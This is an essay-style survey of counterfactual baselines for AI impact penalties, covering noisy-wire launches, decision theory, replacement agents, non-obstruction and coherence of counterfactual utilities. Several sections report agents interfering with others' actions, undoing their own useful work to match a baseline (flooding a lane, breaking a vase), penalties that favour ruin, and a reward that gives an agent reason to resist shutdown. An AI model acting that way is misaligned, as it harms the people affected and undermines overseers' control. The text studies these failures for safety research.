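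The wire doesn't help if the town still sends the signal mainly in good times and then compares all launches with all failures to launch. In nearly all the cases without a launch, nobody sent a signal, so the difference is still about 7.4. The town has to compare the signals that got through with the ones the gas blocked. *Reduced impact AI*, which describes an earlier version of the device, conditions on background knowledge of the world before the launch as well as on X or not-X. If that knowledge includes the fact that the town sent the signal, the baseline is 9.2 and the difference is 1.

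Conditioning and intervention also give different results if the noise is related to anything that matters. Suppose the town always sends the signal, but a poor town maintains its wiring badly, so the wire blocks one signal in a thousand in good times and three in a thousand in bad times. Three-quarters of the failures now happen in bad times, so the baseline falls to 4 and the difference rises from 1 to 3, even though the launch works at least 99.7% of the time.

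Making the noise rarer can make things worse. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a billion, and the chance that a saboteur cuts the wire is one in a million. If the signal doesn't arrive, sabotage is about a thousand times more likely than noise, and a saboteur may well have damaged the pumps too. The baseline would then describe a town under attack. To avoid this, the noise has to be much more common than every other cause of failure, or the designer has to define not-X as "the gas blocked the signal" and nothing else.

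*Reduced impact AI* deals with a problem of this kind. It compares worlds in which the agent sends a message with worlds in which the agent stays off and random fluctuations in a gas type the same message. But if the launch signal failed and a coherent message still appeared, the most likely explanation is that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, switched the agent on. The proposal therefore specifies that the gas produced the message.

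The wire also does not determine what evidence the designer should use to set the baseline. In the earlier example, the staff would keep 80 homes dry in a mild winter and 40 in a severe one. Before the winter, the baseline is 60. If the winter is severe and the agent keeps 85 homes dry, the designer could credit it with 25 homes or with 45.

Philosophers who analyse counterfactuals with probabilities face the same choice. Ernest Adams proposed using the probabilities we had before we learned that the supposition was false, which gives a baseline of 60. Dorothy Edgington, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, would also include anything we learn later that is causally independent of the supposition. This includes the severity of the winter, so her baseline is 40.

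Edgington's version seems better, and it also gives the right answer about the coin. But to use it, the designer must know which later facts the launch affected. The designer can safely use the rainfall but not the level of the river, because the agent has been opening and closing the gates. Randomising the launch doesn't remove the need for this causal knowledge. It also doesn't determine what the town's staff would do after a failed launch, including whether they would try again.

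### Evidence that no longer fits

A courtroom example shows what can go wrong when we change a fact but keep the evidence for it. A journalist testifying in a murder trial blurts out that the accused took part in a gang brawl. The judge tells the jury to carry on as if the journalist hadn't said this. How should a juror do that?

One option is to set "took part in the brawl" to false and cut it off from its causes. But the juror still remembers what the journalist and the judge said, and now needs another explanation for their remarks. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of hearing such remarks about somebody who wasn't in the brawl. She also thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a conspiracy to frame the accused, which would certainly have produced them. Once she rules out that the accused took part, her probability of a conspiracy rises from 0.01% to about 9%. A conspiracy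 to frame him would suggest he is innocent, so she becomes more inclined to acquit him, which can't be what the judge intended.

Conditioning has the same problem, and it can also distort the causes of the brawl. Suppose the accused has a gang tattoo and everyone in the gang took part. If the juror conditions on his not taking part, she needs another explanation for the tattoo, perhaps that somebody tattooed him in his sleep. Intervention doesn't affect the tattoo, because his gang membership caused him to join the brawl. But if the brawl was the gang's initiation ceremony, taking part caused his membership. Setting the brawl to false then makes the tattoo puzzling again, so the verdict could depend on how the juror draws the causal diagram.

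Pearl's three steps avoid the conspiracy because the juror uses the evidence before she changes the fact. She first learns what she can from the remarks, then removes the brawl, and then removes its effects, so nobody in the imagined trial mentions it. But she keeps anything she inferred about the brawl's causes. If the remarks convinced her that the accused belongs to a gang, she still believes it after removing the brawl, which the judge wouldn't want either. The judge wants the verdict of a juror who never heard about the brawl, which requires changing what the juror knows as well as what the accused did.

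Similarly, a running agent's memory may contain thousands of messages from the town's engineers that are evidence that somebody launched it. If it supposes that there was no launch but keeps those messages fixed, it will conclude that it was switched on some other way or that the messages are fake. An agent that knows more about its launch has to set aside more of its knowledge to avoid these conclusions.

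### Chance and chaos

Some questions about what would have happened may have no definite answer, although we have assumed so far that they do. One example is whether a coin that was never tossed would have landed heads if it had been tossed. According to the principle of conditional excluded middle, for any A and C, either C would have happened if A had, or C would not have happened if A had. Stalnaker's theory implies this, because it never selects more than one nearest world. On Lewis's theory, a world with heads and a world with tails can be equally near, and then "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false. Stalnaker replied that it is indeterminate which world is nearest, so one of the two sentences is true, but neither is definitely true.

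A difference utility has the same gap, because there may be no single V0 to subtract if the outcome of a winter without launch depends on chance. Hajek has argued elsewhere that the problem is everywhere and that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. If physics allows a tiny chance that a dropped cup would fly sideways, it isn't strictly true that the cup would have fallen, only that it very probably would have.

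One reply is that, by everyday standards, we can ignore such remote chances. This may work for the cup, but it doesn't help with a fair coin or next month's weather. A more useful reply puts the chance into the counterfactual. It can be true that the coin *would have had a 0.5 chance* of landing heads even if there is no fact about how it would have landed. Calculating expected utility requires only the probabilities, so a town that wants the average difference can keep using a baseline of 60.

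The average isn't always enough, though. The 75-home plan keeps 85 homes dry in a mild winter and 65 in a severe one. If the weather would have been the same without launch, the difference is 5 or 25 homes, and the plan always helps. But weather is chaotic, so even the air disturbed by launching the agent could change it. Suppose the winter without launch would have been mild or severe with equal probability, whatever the actual winter was like. The difference is now −15, 5, 25 or 45, with equal probability. The average is still 15, and no observation could distinguish this case from the first. But the plan now appears to do harm a quarter of the time, so an agent that gives losses more weight than gains will value it less.

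Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate the chaotic version with an agent that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. Because he eats apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. They don't count this as a high impact, since many small things could have swung such a close election. They therefore compare the *probabilities* of events with and without the launch, and ask what somebody could have predicted in advance. This doesn't require a fact about who would have won, but it ignores large effects that nobody could foresee.

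Roth's talk *You should believe and desire what would be best* (2026) discusses a related puzzle. I can bet that a coin will land heads, and someone will toss it only if I bet. I bet and lose. Roth argues that the sentence "If I had refused, then it would have been true that if I had bet, I would have lost" has a probability of 1. Its probability might seem to be only 0.5, because if I had refused there would have been no toss.

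In the argument's second case, you could have vetoed my bet, and it seems clear that you could have prevented me from losing. But your veto would have prevented my loss only if I would have lost without it, so we must be carrying the result of the actual toss over into the world where you veto the bet. Roth proposes as a general rule that what would happen if I took one option doesn't depend on which option I actually take. He acknowledges that such nested sentences are hard to judge and that existing theories don't predict the rule.

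If Roth is right, a launch makes the same difference whether we consider it from the world with the launch or the world without it, which would be convenient for a difference utility. But his examples start from a coin toss that actually happened. If the town launches its agent, the winter without a launch is like a coin that was never tossed, and the rule gives no result for it.

### When acting otherwise is impossible

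The agent's own choices raise a different problem. A failed launch may be unlikely, but it is logically possible. The flood agent, however, is a program. If it is deterministic, which plan it chooses on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the answer to a long division. Suppose it chooses the 90-home plan. To work out what would have happened if it had chosen the 75-home plan, we have to suppose something logically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible.

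Some counterpossibles make intuitive sense. We can work out how internet security would fail if certain mathematical problems were easy, even if they are provably hard. But in standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so we can't use logic alone to tell which counterpossibles are sensible.

Conditioning fails here because the program has zero probability of doing anything other than what it does, so conditioning on a different action would mean dividing by zero. The obvious remedy is to add some randomness, as the wire does for the launch, but Soares and Fallenstein object that this can introduce misleading correlations. Imagine an agent that almost always takes a worse action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot to be reset. Conditioning on the best action includes this damage in its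 expected utility, so it can look like the worse action.

We can always intervene on the agent's action if the causal model represents it as a single variable. But a detailed model of a computer has variables for transistors and none for "the action", and if the agent runs on several machines, it is hard to know where to intervene.

An intervention can also change one of two choices that must match while leaving the other as it was. Soares and Fallenstein use the prisoner's dilemma to show this, and we can adapt it to two towns running identical copies of a program. Each copy can share its town's spare pumps or keep them. If both share, each town gains 2, and if both keep their pumps, each gains 1. If only one shares, its town gains nothing and the other gains 3. Suppose the other copy shares with probability p. An intervention on one copy leaves p unchanged, so its town gains 2p on average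 if it shares and 2p + 1 if it keeps its pumps. Both copies therefore keep their pumps, and each town gains 1 instead of the 2 it would have gained if both had shared.

The calculation includes cases in which one copy shares and the other doesn't, which is impossible for identical programs in identical situations. Many decision theorists still think keeping the pumps is rational, because neither copy's action causes the other's. Soares and Fallenstein disagree and favour updateless decision theory, which evaluates each option by supposing that the program chooses it wherever it runs. Sharing is then worth 2 and keeping is worth 1.

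It is hard to say exactly what else changes when the program's output changes. One approach is to add the program to the causal diagram as its own variable, with arrows to everything that runs it. But whoever draws the diagram then has to recognise the same program when it is written in another language, and decide what happens to a neighbour that does what the agent does 80% of the time, or that acts on a rough prediction of what the agent will do.

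The other approach uses proofs instead of diagrams. The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and for each one it looks for an action for which it can prove "if the program takes this action, this outcome follows". It returns the first action it finds. In the example of the two towns, it finds no proof that either action leads to a gain of 3. It then finds a proof that sharing leads to a gain of 2, so it returns sharing.

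This can give very wrong answers when we use it to evaluate another program. Suppose a program can choose High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and always chooses Low. We can then prove that it doesn't choose Medium. Since anything follows from a contradiction, we can also prove that *if* it chooses Medium, it gets 3. A procedure that considers Medium before High will therefore report that Medium is the best choice.

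Soares and Fallenstein show that the error doesn't arise when the procedure evaluates itself. Suppose it could prove that it wouldn't take some action. It could then also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. It would have to choose either that action, which would contradict the first proof, or another one that really does lead to the best outcome. So the procedure always gets the best outcome that it can prove to be attainable. But it can't run on a real computer, because it would have to determine whether a proof exists without searching forever. It also can't handle outcomes that are merely probable.

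## What the world without launch contains

If the town reads "if nobody had launched the agent" as an intervention on the launch, it still has to work out what would happen over the whole winter that follows. The engineers might try again the next morning, a rival company might offer its own agent, or half the pump crew might already have found other jobs. We ignored these possibilities when we set our baseline of 60 dry homes, and assumed that the staff ran the pumps by hand until spring.

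### Trying again

In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the launch signal travels along a noisy wire and may not arrive. They concede in a footnote that after a failed launch, the designers would probably doubt their estimate of how likely a failure was and switch the agent on again. The footnote cites possible remedies in other work but doesn't develop them.

If the town tries again, the winter "without" the agent has the agent in it, only a day late. The same goes for a rival who would step in with a similar one. Let q be the probability that such an agent ends up running anyway, and let V* be the value of a world with no such agent at all. If the replacement would do exactly what the original does, then

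V0 = qV1 + (1 − q)V*

V1 − V0 = (1 − q)(V1 − V*)

With q = 0.9, V* = 60 and the 90-home plan, the baseline rises to 87 and the measured difference falls from 30 homes to 3. The measured difference also shrinks for disasters. If V1 = −100 and V* = 0, the baseline is −90, so the difference is −10 instead of −100.

A company deciding whether to launch should use −10, because refusing would avert the disaster only one time in ten. For sharing out blame, Shapley values seem fairer. Suppose each of two companies would launch a ruinous agent if the other held back, and a second agent would do no further damage. If both launch, each company's launch makes a difference of 0, even though the world loses 100. Shapley values assign 50 of the loss to each company, although one company's refusal alone would have prevented none of it.

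Replacement doesn't change how an agent that maximises the difference ranks its plans, because it multiplies every score by 1 − q. The exception is q = 1, when every plan scores 0. But replacement can change the choice of an agent with an impact penalty, because it shrinks the penalty and leaves the task reward the same. Suppose the agent's utility is u − μR, where u is the task reward, R is the size of the difference and μ = 1. A harmless plan has u = 5 and R = 0, while a ruinous plan has u = 20 and, without replacement, R = 100. The ruinous plan then scores 20 − 100 = −80, so the agent picks the harmless one. With q = 0.9, R falls to 10 and the ruinous plan scores 20 − 10 = 10, so the agent picks it over the harmless plan, which still scores 5.

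The obvious repair is to measure from V* instead, but the designer then has to say which agents count as "such" agents. It is easy to exclude one particular program but hard to exclude every system powerful enough to do similar things, since a large organisation with good software might qualify. The designer also has to explain why nobody tries again. If we condition on an eager town giving up after one failure, we will probably infer that something else went wrong, perhaps a fatal accident or a national ban. Intervening avoids that inference, but then the designer needs an "off" setting for every later attempt, and the engineers in the model see the switch fail each time.

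### When every agent expects the same disaster

So far we have assumed that the replacement copies the original's plan. If the agent instead treats the replacement's behaviour as fixed, an impact penalty can push it towards disastrous actions.

Suppose the replacement would ruin the world, at −100, and would launch with probability q = 0.9. The baseline is then −90. Harmless behaviour leaves the world at 0, which is 90 away from the baseline, while ruin is only 10 away. A penalty on departures in either direction therefore favours ruin, as it does whenever q is above one half. If the replacement has the same kind of penalty, with this agent in its baseline, each agent's expected behaviour sets the other's baseline. Ruin is then stable, because an agent that expects the other to ruin the world is penalised less for ruin than for harmless behaviour. Harmless behaviour is equally stable, because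 if each agent expects the other to be harmless, the baseline is 0 and ruin is 100 away. The penalty does not determine which of these patterns the agents fall into.

Penalising only outcomes worse than the baseline would remove the incentive to cause ruin, because a harmless agent would then receive no penalty. But the penalty for ruin would still be only 10.

One critic of the noisy-wire design posed a dilemma about what its designers will fall back on if the agent fails to start. If the fallback is safe, they could have used it in the first place, and if it isn't, the baseline contains a disaster for the agent to match. This is slightly oversimplified, since the town's fallback, a crew with hand pumps, is safe but less effective than the agent. The dilemma is a real difficulty for designers whose only fallback is another powerful agent.

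### People who know about the launch

A failed launch also affects what people do. Engineers who thought failure almost impossible will suspect sabotage, and may spend the winter investigating it instead of working on the pumps. A successful launch changes people's behaviour too, before the agent has done anything. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the agent in a box, mainly so that nobody outside can tell whether it is running. Any visible effect then comes from the agent's decisions and not from its existence. This might work for an agent that answers questions, but not for one that controls the town's sluice gates, because people can see the gates move.

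Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent nobody deployed differs from one that somebody deployed and that then does nothing, because its presence alone can affect its surroundings. For the town the gap could be large. Here are three winters that someone might describe as "without the agent", with some invented numbers:

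- The council votes against the agent in March and keeps its full pump crew. 60 homes stay dry.
- The council votes for the agent and lets half the crew go, and the launch signal fails in November. The remaining staff keep 45 homes dry.
- The agent starts in November but never sends a command. The staff stay at home because they think it is in charge, and 10 homes stay dry.

The 90-home plan makes a difference of 30, 45 or 80 homes, depending on the winter we compare it with.

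The first two baselines differ in when the histories diverge. A council deciding in March whether to buy the agent should use 60. An engineer deciding in November whether to launch it should use 45, because the crew is gone whatever she decides. The extra 15 homes come from the town's preparations for the agent, not from any improvement in the agent. A supplier whose fee depends on the difference would therefore prefer a later divergence and have a reason to encourage the town to let its crew go.

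### The date of the comparison

The designer also has to choose an end date. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures compares the two worlds at some later time, perhaps 50 years on. A comparison next spring would miss the collapse of a flood wall that fails in its fifth winter, but a late date gives other people more time to launch a replacement.

In some cases, no single comparison date works. Suppose that a similar agent would start three months after a failed launch, and that either agent would build a device that does its damage in month four. The worlds with and without the launch are then both undamaged in month two and equally damaged in month five. Delaying the relaunch helps only if the delay is longer than any agent would be willing to wait. The utility function penalizes the plan only if the penalty applies during the first three months and counts the unfinished device as a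 departure from the world without launch.

### Non-obstruction and its regress

Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, proposed a standard that depends heavily on the unlaunched world. Take a set S of goals that people might turn out to have. For each goal P in S, work out how well people could achieve P, by their own best plan for it, with the agent on and with it off. The agent is non-obstructive if, for every P in S,

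V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off)

So switching the agent on must not leave people worse placed to pursue any goal in the set. This requirement is meant to capture why we would want an agent we can correct, without our having to know our final goals in advance. Carey and Everitt (2023) later analysed it formally in *Human Control*, alongside other proposals for keeping people in charge of AI systems.

A commenter objected that the off state may contain another agent. If the switch fails and people reboot, a second non-obstructive agent starts, and its standard refers to a world in which that second agent failed to start. That world contains a third agent, and so on. The commenter expected people's prospects with the agent on and off to become almost identical, until the imagined people gave up and did something else. He suggested, very tentatively, that after several hundred failures the only people still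 rebooting would be those who enjoy it, and that the agent might end up serving their unusual tastes.

A little algebra shows how serious the regress is. Suppose the town could keep H homes dry by hand and A homes with the agent running, and would reboot after a failure with probability r. If every agent in the series is alike, non-obstruction requires

A ≥ rA + (1 − r)H

For any r below 1 this simplifies to A ≥ H, so the regress weakens the exact standard only at r = 1, where any outcome passes. But the agent has to estimate these quantities, and Turner has accepted that the standard might need a small margin for other reasons. If the agent only has to preserve 98% of what people could achieve with it off, then with r = 0.99 and H = 60, an agent that reduces the town to 20 dry homes passes. The off state is worth 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 60 = 20.4, and 98% of that is just under 20.

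Turner replied that he meant the off state to be read reasonably, as what the designers would do if they pursued their goals by their own power. He suggested limiting the imagined period, for example to a month, to exclude unrelated later catastrophes. Imagining such a month, he isn't tempted to switch on a similar agent. He also intends non-obstruction as a way to think about what we want from correctable agents, not as a rule for an agent to compute.

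The reply seems good enough for that purpose, since it amounts to setting r = 0. It is much less help to a designer who has to write the standard into a program, because someone must then define "reasonable". A month is also too short to cover the town's winter, and a longer period would include the reboots again.

### Baselines for agents that act repeatedly

The flood agent sends commands every few minutes, so a designer can ask what would happen without any of its commands or without only the next one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines for such agents, and treats the choice of baseline separately from how to measure distance from it.

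- The *starting state* is the world exactly as it was when the agent began.
- *Never having acted* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.
- *Not acting from now on* is the world that would follow if the agent had behaved as it did until a moment ago and then stopped. Krakovna and colleagues use the name "stepwise inaction".

Let s₀ be the starting state and s_t the state after t steps. The baselines at step t are s₀, the state reached by doing nothing for t steps from s₀, and the state reached by doing nothing for one step from s_{t−1}. The last needs only a forecast from the present, as Naiff and Goel (2023) note in *Low-impact agency*. The second requires reconstructing a past that didn't happen, which gets harder the longer the agent has been running.

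To compare them, consider one evening of the agent's work. At six o'clock Mill Lane is dry, but the river will flood it at eight unless the agent shuts a gate. The agent gets a one-time reward if the lane is dry at half past eight. To power the gate's motor, it has to switch off the pump that protects the allotments, which will flood by midnight unless it switches the pump back on. At seven, residents will empty the town's sandbag store, whose lock the agent controls. The agent is penalized for departures from the baseline, and differences in flooding count for much more than differences in the gate's position.

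| Baseline | Compared world at nine o'clock | Lock the sandbag store? | Reopen the gate after payment? | Switch the pump back on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Store full, lane dry, pump on | Yes | No | Yes |
| Never having acted | Store empty, lane flooded, pump on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Not acting from now on | Store empty, lane dry, pump off | No | No | No |
| *What the town wants* | | No | No | Yes |

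The last three columns give what each penalty encourages. None of the baselines matches what the town wants.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent treats every change as a departure from it, including changes that other people make for good reasons. Krakovna and colleagues call an agent's attempts to prevent such changes interference. They tested for it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal elsewhere. With the starting-state baseline and either of the two more sensitive distance measures, the agent took the dish off the belt. With the other two baselines, it left the dish on the belt.

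### Offsetting

Reopening the gate is an example of offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own actions to return to the baseline. Mill Lane is under water in the world where the agent never acted. Once the agent has its payment, it floods the lane, because a dry lane is a departure from that baseline and keeps lowering the agent's score.

Krakovna and colleagues produced this behaviour with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent earned 50 points for taking the vase off before it fell and broke. When the baseline was the world in which the agent had never acted, most of the distance measures led it to rescue the vase, collect its points and put the vase back on the belt. It didn't do this with either of the other baselines. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 on the same task, so here the penalty caused the damage it was supposed to prevent.

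A baseline of not acting from now on removes the incentive, because the rescued vase is already part of the baseline by the next step. But it also removes the incentive for repairs that we want. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A designer can make the agent look ahead, so that it is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. But the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by going back to close the door. The allotment pump works the same way.

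The good and bad cases differ in whether the effect belongs to the task. The purpose of shutting the gate is to keep the lane dry, and stopping the pump is only a means to that. The 2020 paper therefore recommends returning to the baseline in which the agent never acted, and letting the task reward protect the task's results. The town would pay the agent for every hour that Mill Lane stays dry instead of once at half past eight. The agent would then lose money by reopening the gate but would still have a reason to restart the pump.

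Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm that comes with the finished task. Many tasks also have no clear finishing state. An agent that earns points for as long as the lane is dry also has a new reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still unsolved, and that the field needs a baseline that allows only the good kind of offsetting.

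Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise where the agent plans for a limited period and compares the result with what would have happened if it had done nothing since the period began. If the period were one evening, the agent would restart the pump. It might also reopen the gate, but they think bad offsetting may be tolerable in the short term. They worry more about long-term offsetting, because people build their lives around what the agent has done. If families have moved in behind a flood wall the agent built ten years ago, returning to the world where it never acted would flood their homes.

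### A default or a safe course

These authors also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy. For a cleaning robot, doing nothing is usually safe, but a car on a motorway will crash if its driver does nothing. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help, since the agent may have taken over when the car was already moving. Krakovna and colleagues had noted in a 2018 paper that on a winding road, doing nothing from any moment onward leads to a crash, so an agent whose actions are compared with doing nothing from now on gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The flood agent is in the same position in the middle of a storm, when almost any damage it does through carelessness is smaller than the damage from sending no commands.

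In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say the baseline should represent what happens by default, good or bad. It is meant to filter out events the agent didn't cause, so the agent has no reason to interfere with them. They used the sushi restaurant again to test an agent that earned a bonus for keeping future tasks possible. Without a baseline, the agent took the dish every time, since no future task can involve a dish that somebody has eaten. It never took the dish when the bonus counted only tasks that would have remained possible by default.

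Even a default is hard to state when chance affects events. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. A baseline that averages over both cases can't distinguish them. The agent needs to know which case it is in, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how it could know this outside a simulation, where a programmer can rerun the same random events.

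Later work has mostly used an existing baseline despite its faults. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses inaction from the current moment on, because the agent is then penalized only once for each action and not at all for doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) treats inaction baselines as related to its own reference value for judging an agent's performance. It also describes an alternative that Kosoy proposed in 2021 for agents that can hand any decision to a human, in which the baseline is an agent that always does so. In the town, the staff would then make every decision that winter, and the number of homes that stay dry would be closer to the original 60 than to the 10 that stay dry when the agent is idle and the staff stay at home.

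*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to price the risks of AI agents. The method compares an agent's action with a default action and charges a toll based on the comparison. A contract fixes the default for each situation in advance, so the operator can't look at the toll and then pick whichever default makes the agent's effect look smallest. The parties still have to agree on a default when they write the contract, and a supplier who knows the town's plans for its pump crew has reason to propose one that makes its agent's effect look small.

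## Whether caring about what did not happen is coherent

Several statisticians argue that anyone who cares about counterfactual outcomes will make inconsistent choices. This objection applies even if a designer has settled exactly what the unlaunched world contains. The usual test of consistency is a short list of axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Whether a counterfactual utility function satisfies these axioms depends on what we count as an outcome.

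### The axioms

The axioms concern preferences between lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
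- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when A is likely enough, and worse than B when C is likely enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks them in the same order. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

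The axioms do not define what counts as an outcome. For a physician, a complete outcome could be "the patient died" or "the patient died and would have lived on the standard treatment." If outcomes exclude what would have happened, two treatments with the same death rate are the same lottery, and a physician who prefers one because of what would otherwise have happened violates the axioms. If outcomes include it, the treatments may be different lotteries, and she can prefer either without violating the axioms.

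### Two guns

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, test a rule that other statisticians had proposed to express "first do no harm". The rule scores a switch from an old treatment to a new one as +0.5 if it saves a patient who would have died on the old one, −1 if it kills a patient who would have lived, and 0 if the outcome is the same either way.

Suppose the old treatment is a game of Russian roulette that kills with probability 1/6, and the new treatment is one that kills with probability 1/7. Gelman and Mikhaeil assume that the two results are independent, so we can multiply the probabilities.

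| Old gun | New gun | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 5/6 × 6/7 = 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 | −1 |

The expected score is

0.5 × 6/42 − 1 × 5/42 = 3/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

The score is negative, so a player who follows the rule keeps the old gun, even though switching would raise the chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7. The flood agent that counted losses double made the same mistake of rejecting a stochastically dominant option when it refused to open its gate.

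Gelman and Mikhaeil see two ways out. One is to score survival alone, which abandons "do no harm". The other is to redefine a potential outcome. Nothing about the player determines which chamber comes up, so they assign each gun a probability of survival instead of a definite result, and apply the rule to the probabilities. Switching raises everybody's chance of survival by 6/7 − 5/6 = 1/42. Half of that, 1/84, is positive, so the player switches.

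They would keep the original calculation for some other cases. Suppose an antidote to a deadly snakebite fails in people with a certain genetic condition, who make up a sixth of the population. A new antidote fails only in people with a different, independent condition, who make up a seventh. The proportions are the same as with the guns, but here switching would kill particular people, even if nobody knows who they are, and a physician might well hesitate to switch.

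Another of Gelman and Mikhaeil's examples shows that the line between the two kinds of case is blurry. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but it can choose to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. As with the snakebite, each customer's fate is fixed. But nothing that matters distinguishes the customers it would lose, so Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat the result as random. In their view, the right calculation depends on why we wanted to avoid harm.

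### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, take aim at transitivity. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active, and rank six outcomes from worst to best:

1. Death
2. Tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics
3. Tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. Latent tuberculosis
5. Cure with side effects
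6. Cure without side effects

With no treatment, 1/6 of patients get outcome 1 and 5/6 get outcome 4. With strong antibiotics, half get outcome 2 and half get outcome 5. With weak antibiotics, 5/6 get outcome 3 and 1/6 get outcome 6.

Suppose a physician prefers whichever of two treatments would give more patients the better outcome. If patients' outcomes on the different treatments are independent, strong antibiotics beat no treatment for 7/12 of patients, weak antibiotics beat strong ones for 7/12, and no treatment beats weak antibiotics for 25/36, so the physician's preferences form a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud show that however the outcomes are correlated, the first two proportions cannot fall below 1/2, nor the third below 2/3. Even if the first two comparisons are ties, preferring no treatment to weak antibiotics violates transitivity.

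The circle arises because the physician counts how many patients do better and ignores how much better they do, so escaping death counts as much as escaping some nausea. If she gives each outcome a utility and compares the averages, every treatment has a single score and the circle disappears. The ranking then depends on the utilities. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. The plain difference V1 − V0 also avoids circles, because its average is the difference between two treatments' scores.

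A patient might have circular preferences among no treatment, weak antibiotics and strong antibiotics. A "money pump" can exploit her only if she compares each treatment with the one she has now and forgets about the third. She then pays a pound to switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, another to switch to weak ones and a third to go back to no treatment, which leaves her three pounds poorer. Gelman and Mikhaeil say it should be possible to construct a money pump or some other absurd result for any incoherent rule, but their only example is the choice of guns.

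### Counting more as an outcome

Koch and colleagues answer both objections by broadening the definition of an outcome. In their framework, an outcome consists of the decision, the results that each available decision would have produced, and any relevant characteristics of the person affected. They apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to lotteries over these broader outcomes. Preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a counterfactual utility ũ(d; y₀, y₁) whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order. The proof is short because the original theorem applies to outcomes of any kind.

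A fifth axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between any two lotteries that involve the same decision, the same kind of person and the same probabilities for what actually happens, whatever would have happened under the other decisions. Preferences that satisfy all five axioms have a standard utility. The first four axioms allow counterfactual utilities, so someone who rejects such utilities has to defend the fifth, which is close to ethical actualism.

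On this view, the player who keeps the old gun has a strange but consistent preference. A player with standard utilities will also keep the old gun if she thinks the trouble of switching outweighs 1/42 of a life, and nobody would conclude from this that standard utilities are incoherent.

Koch and colleagues also give a case where the preference looks more sensible. A judge can release an arrestee or impose cash bail, which may mean detention before trial. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would avoid it with bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 6/42 of arrestees, about 14%, but leads to the rearrest of another 5/42, about 12%, who would have avoided it if released. A judge who thinks harm from state coercion is twice as bad as a failure to prevent an offence will choose release.

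This is a better case for the rule than the guns, but it also relies on independence, which is doubtful here. Let b be the share of arrestees who would be rearrested either way. Bail then prevents 1/6 − b of rearrests and causes 1/7 − b, so its score is

0.5 × (1/6 − b) − (1/7 − b) = (b − 5/42)/2

Independence implies that b is only 1/42. But people who would reoffend if released are presumably more likely than others to reoffend on bail. If b is above 5/42 (about 12%), a judge with the same values should impose bail.

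### Menus and contexts

Koch and colleagues address the tuberculosis circle by distinguishing two ways of using a counterfactual utility to choose between treatments. In the menu-dependent way, which Sawant and Stensrud assume, the physician compares each treatment only with the others available at the time. This can produce circles. But "strong antibiotics when the alternative was no treatment" and "strong antibiotics when the alternative was weak ones" are then different outcomes, so the circle doesn't violate transitivity among outcomes that are described together with their alternatives.

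Koch and colleagues restate an earlier result on when menu-dependent choices between pairs are free of circles whatever the correlations. The utility has to be a standard utility plus a term that stays the same if we swap the two results. The plain difference between the chosen and the rejected result qualifies, because

y_chosen − y_rejected = 2y_chosen − (y_chosen + y_rejected)

In the context-dependent approach, the physician lists all the treatments in advance and scores each one against the full list, including any that are unavailable today. Each treatment has one score, so her preferences cannot form a cycle and the money pump fails. However, her preference between two treatments can now depend on a third that nobody can choose.

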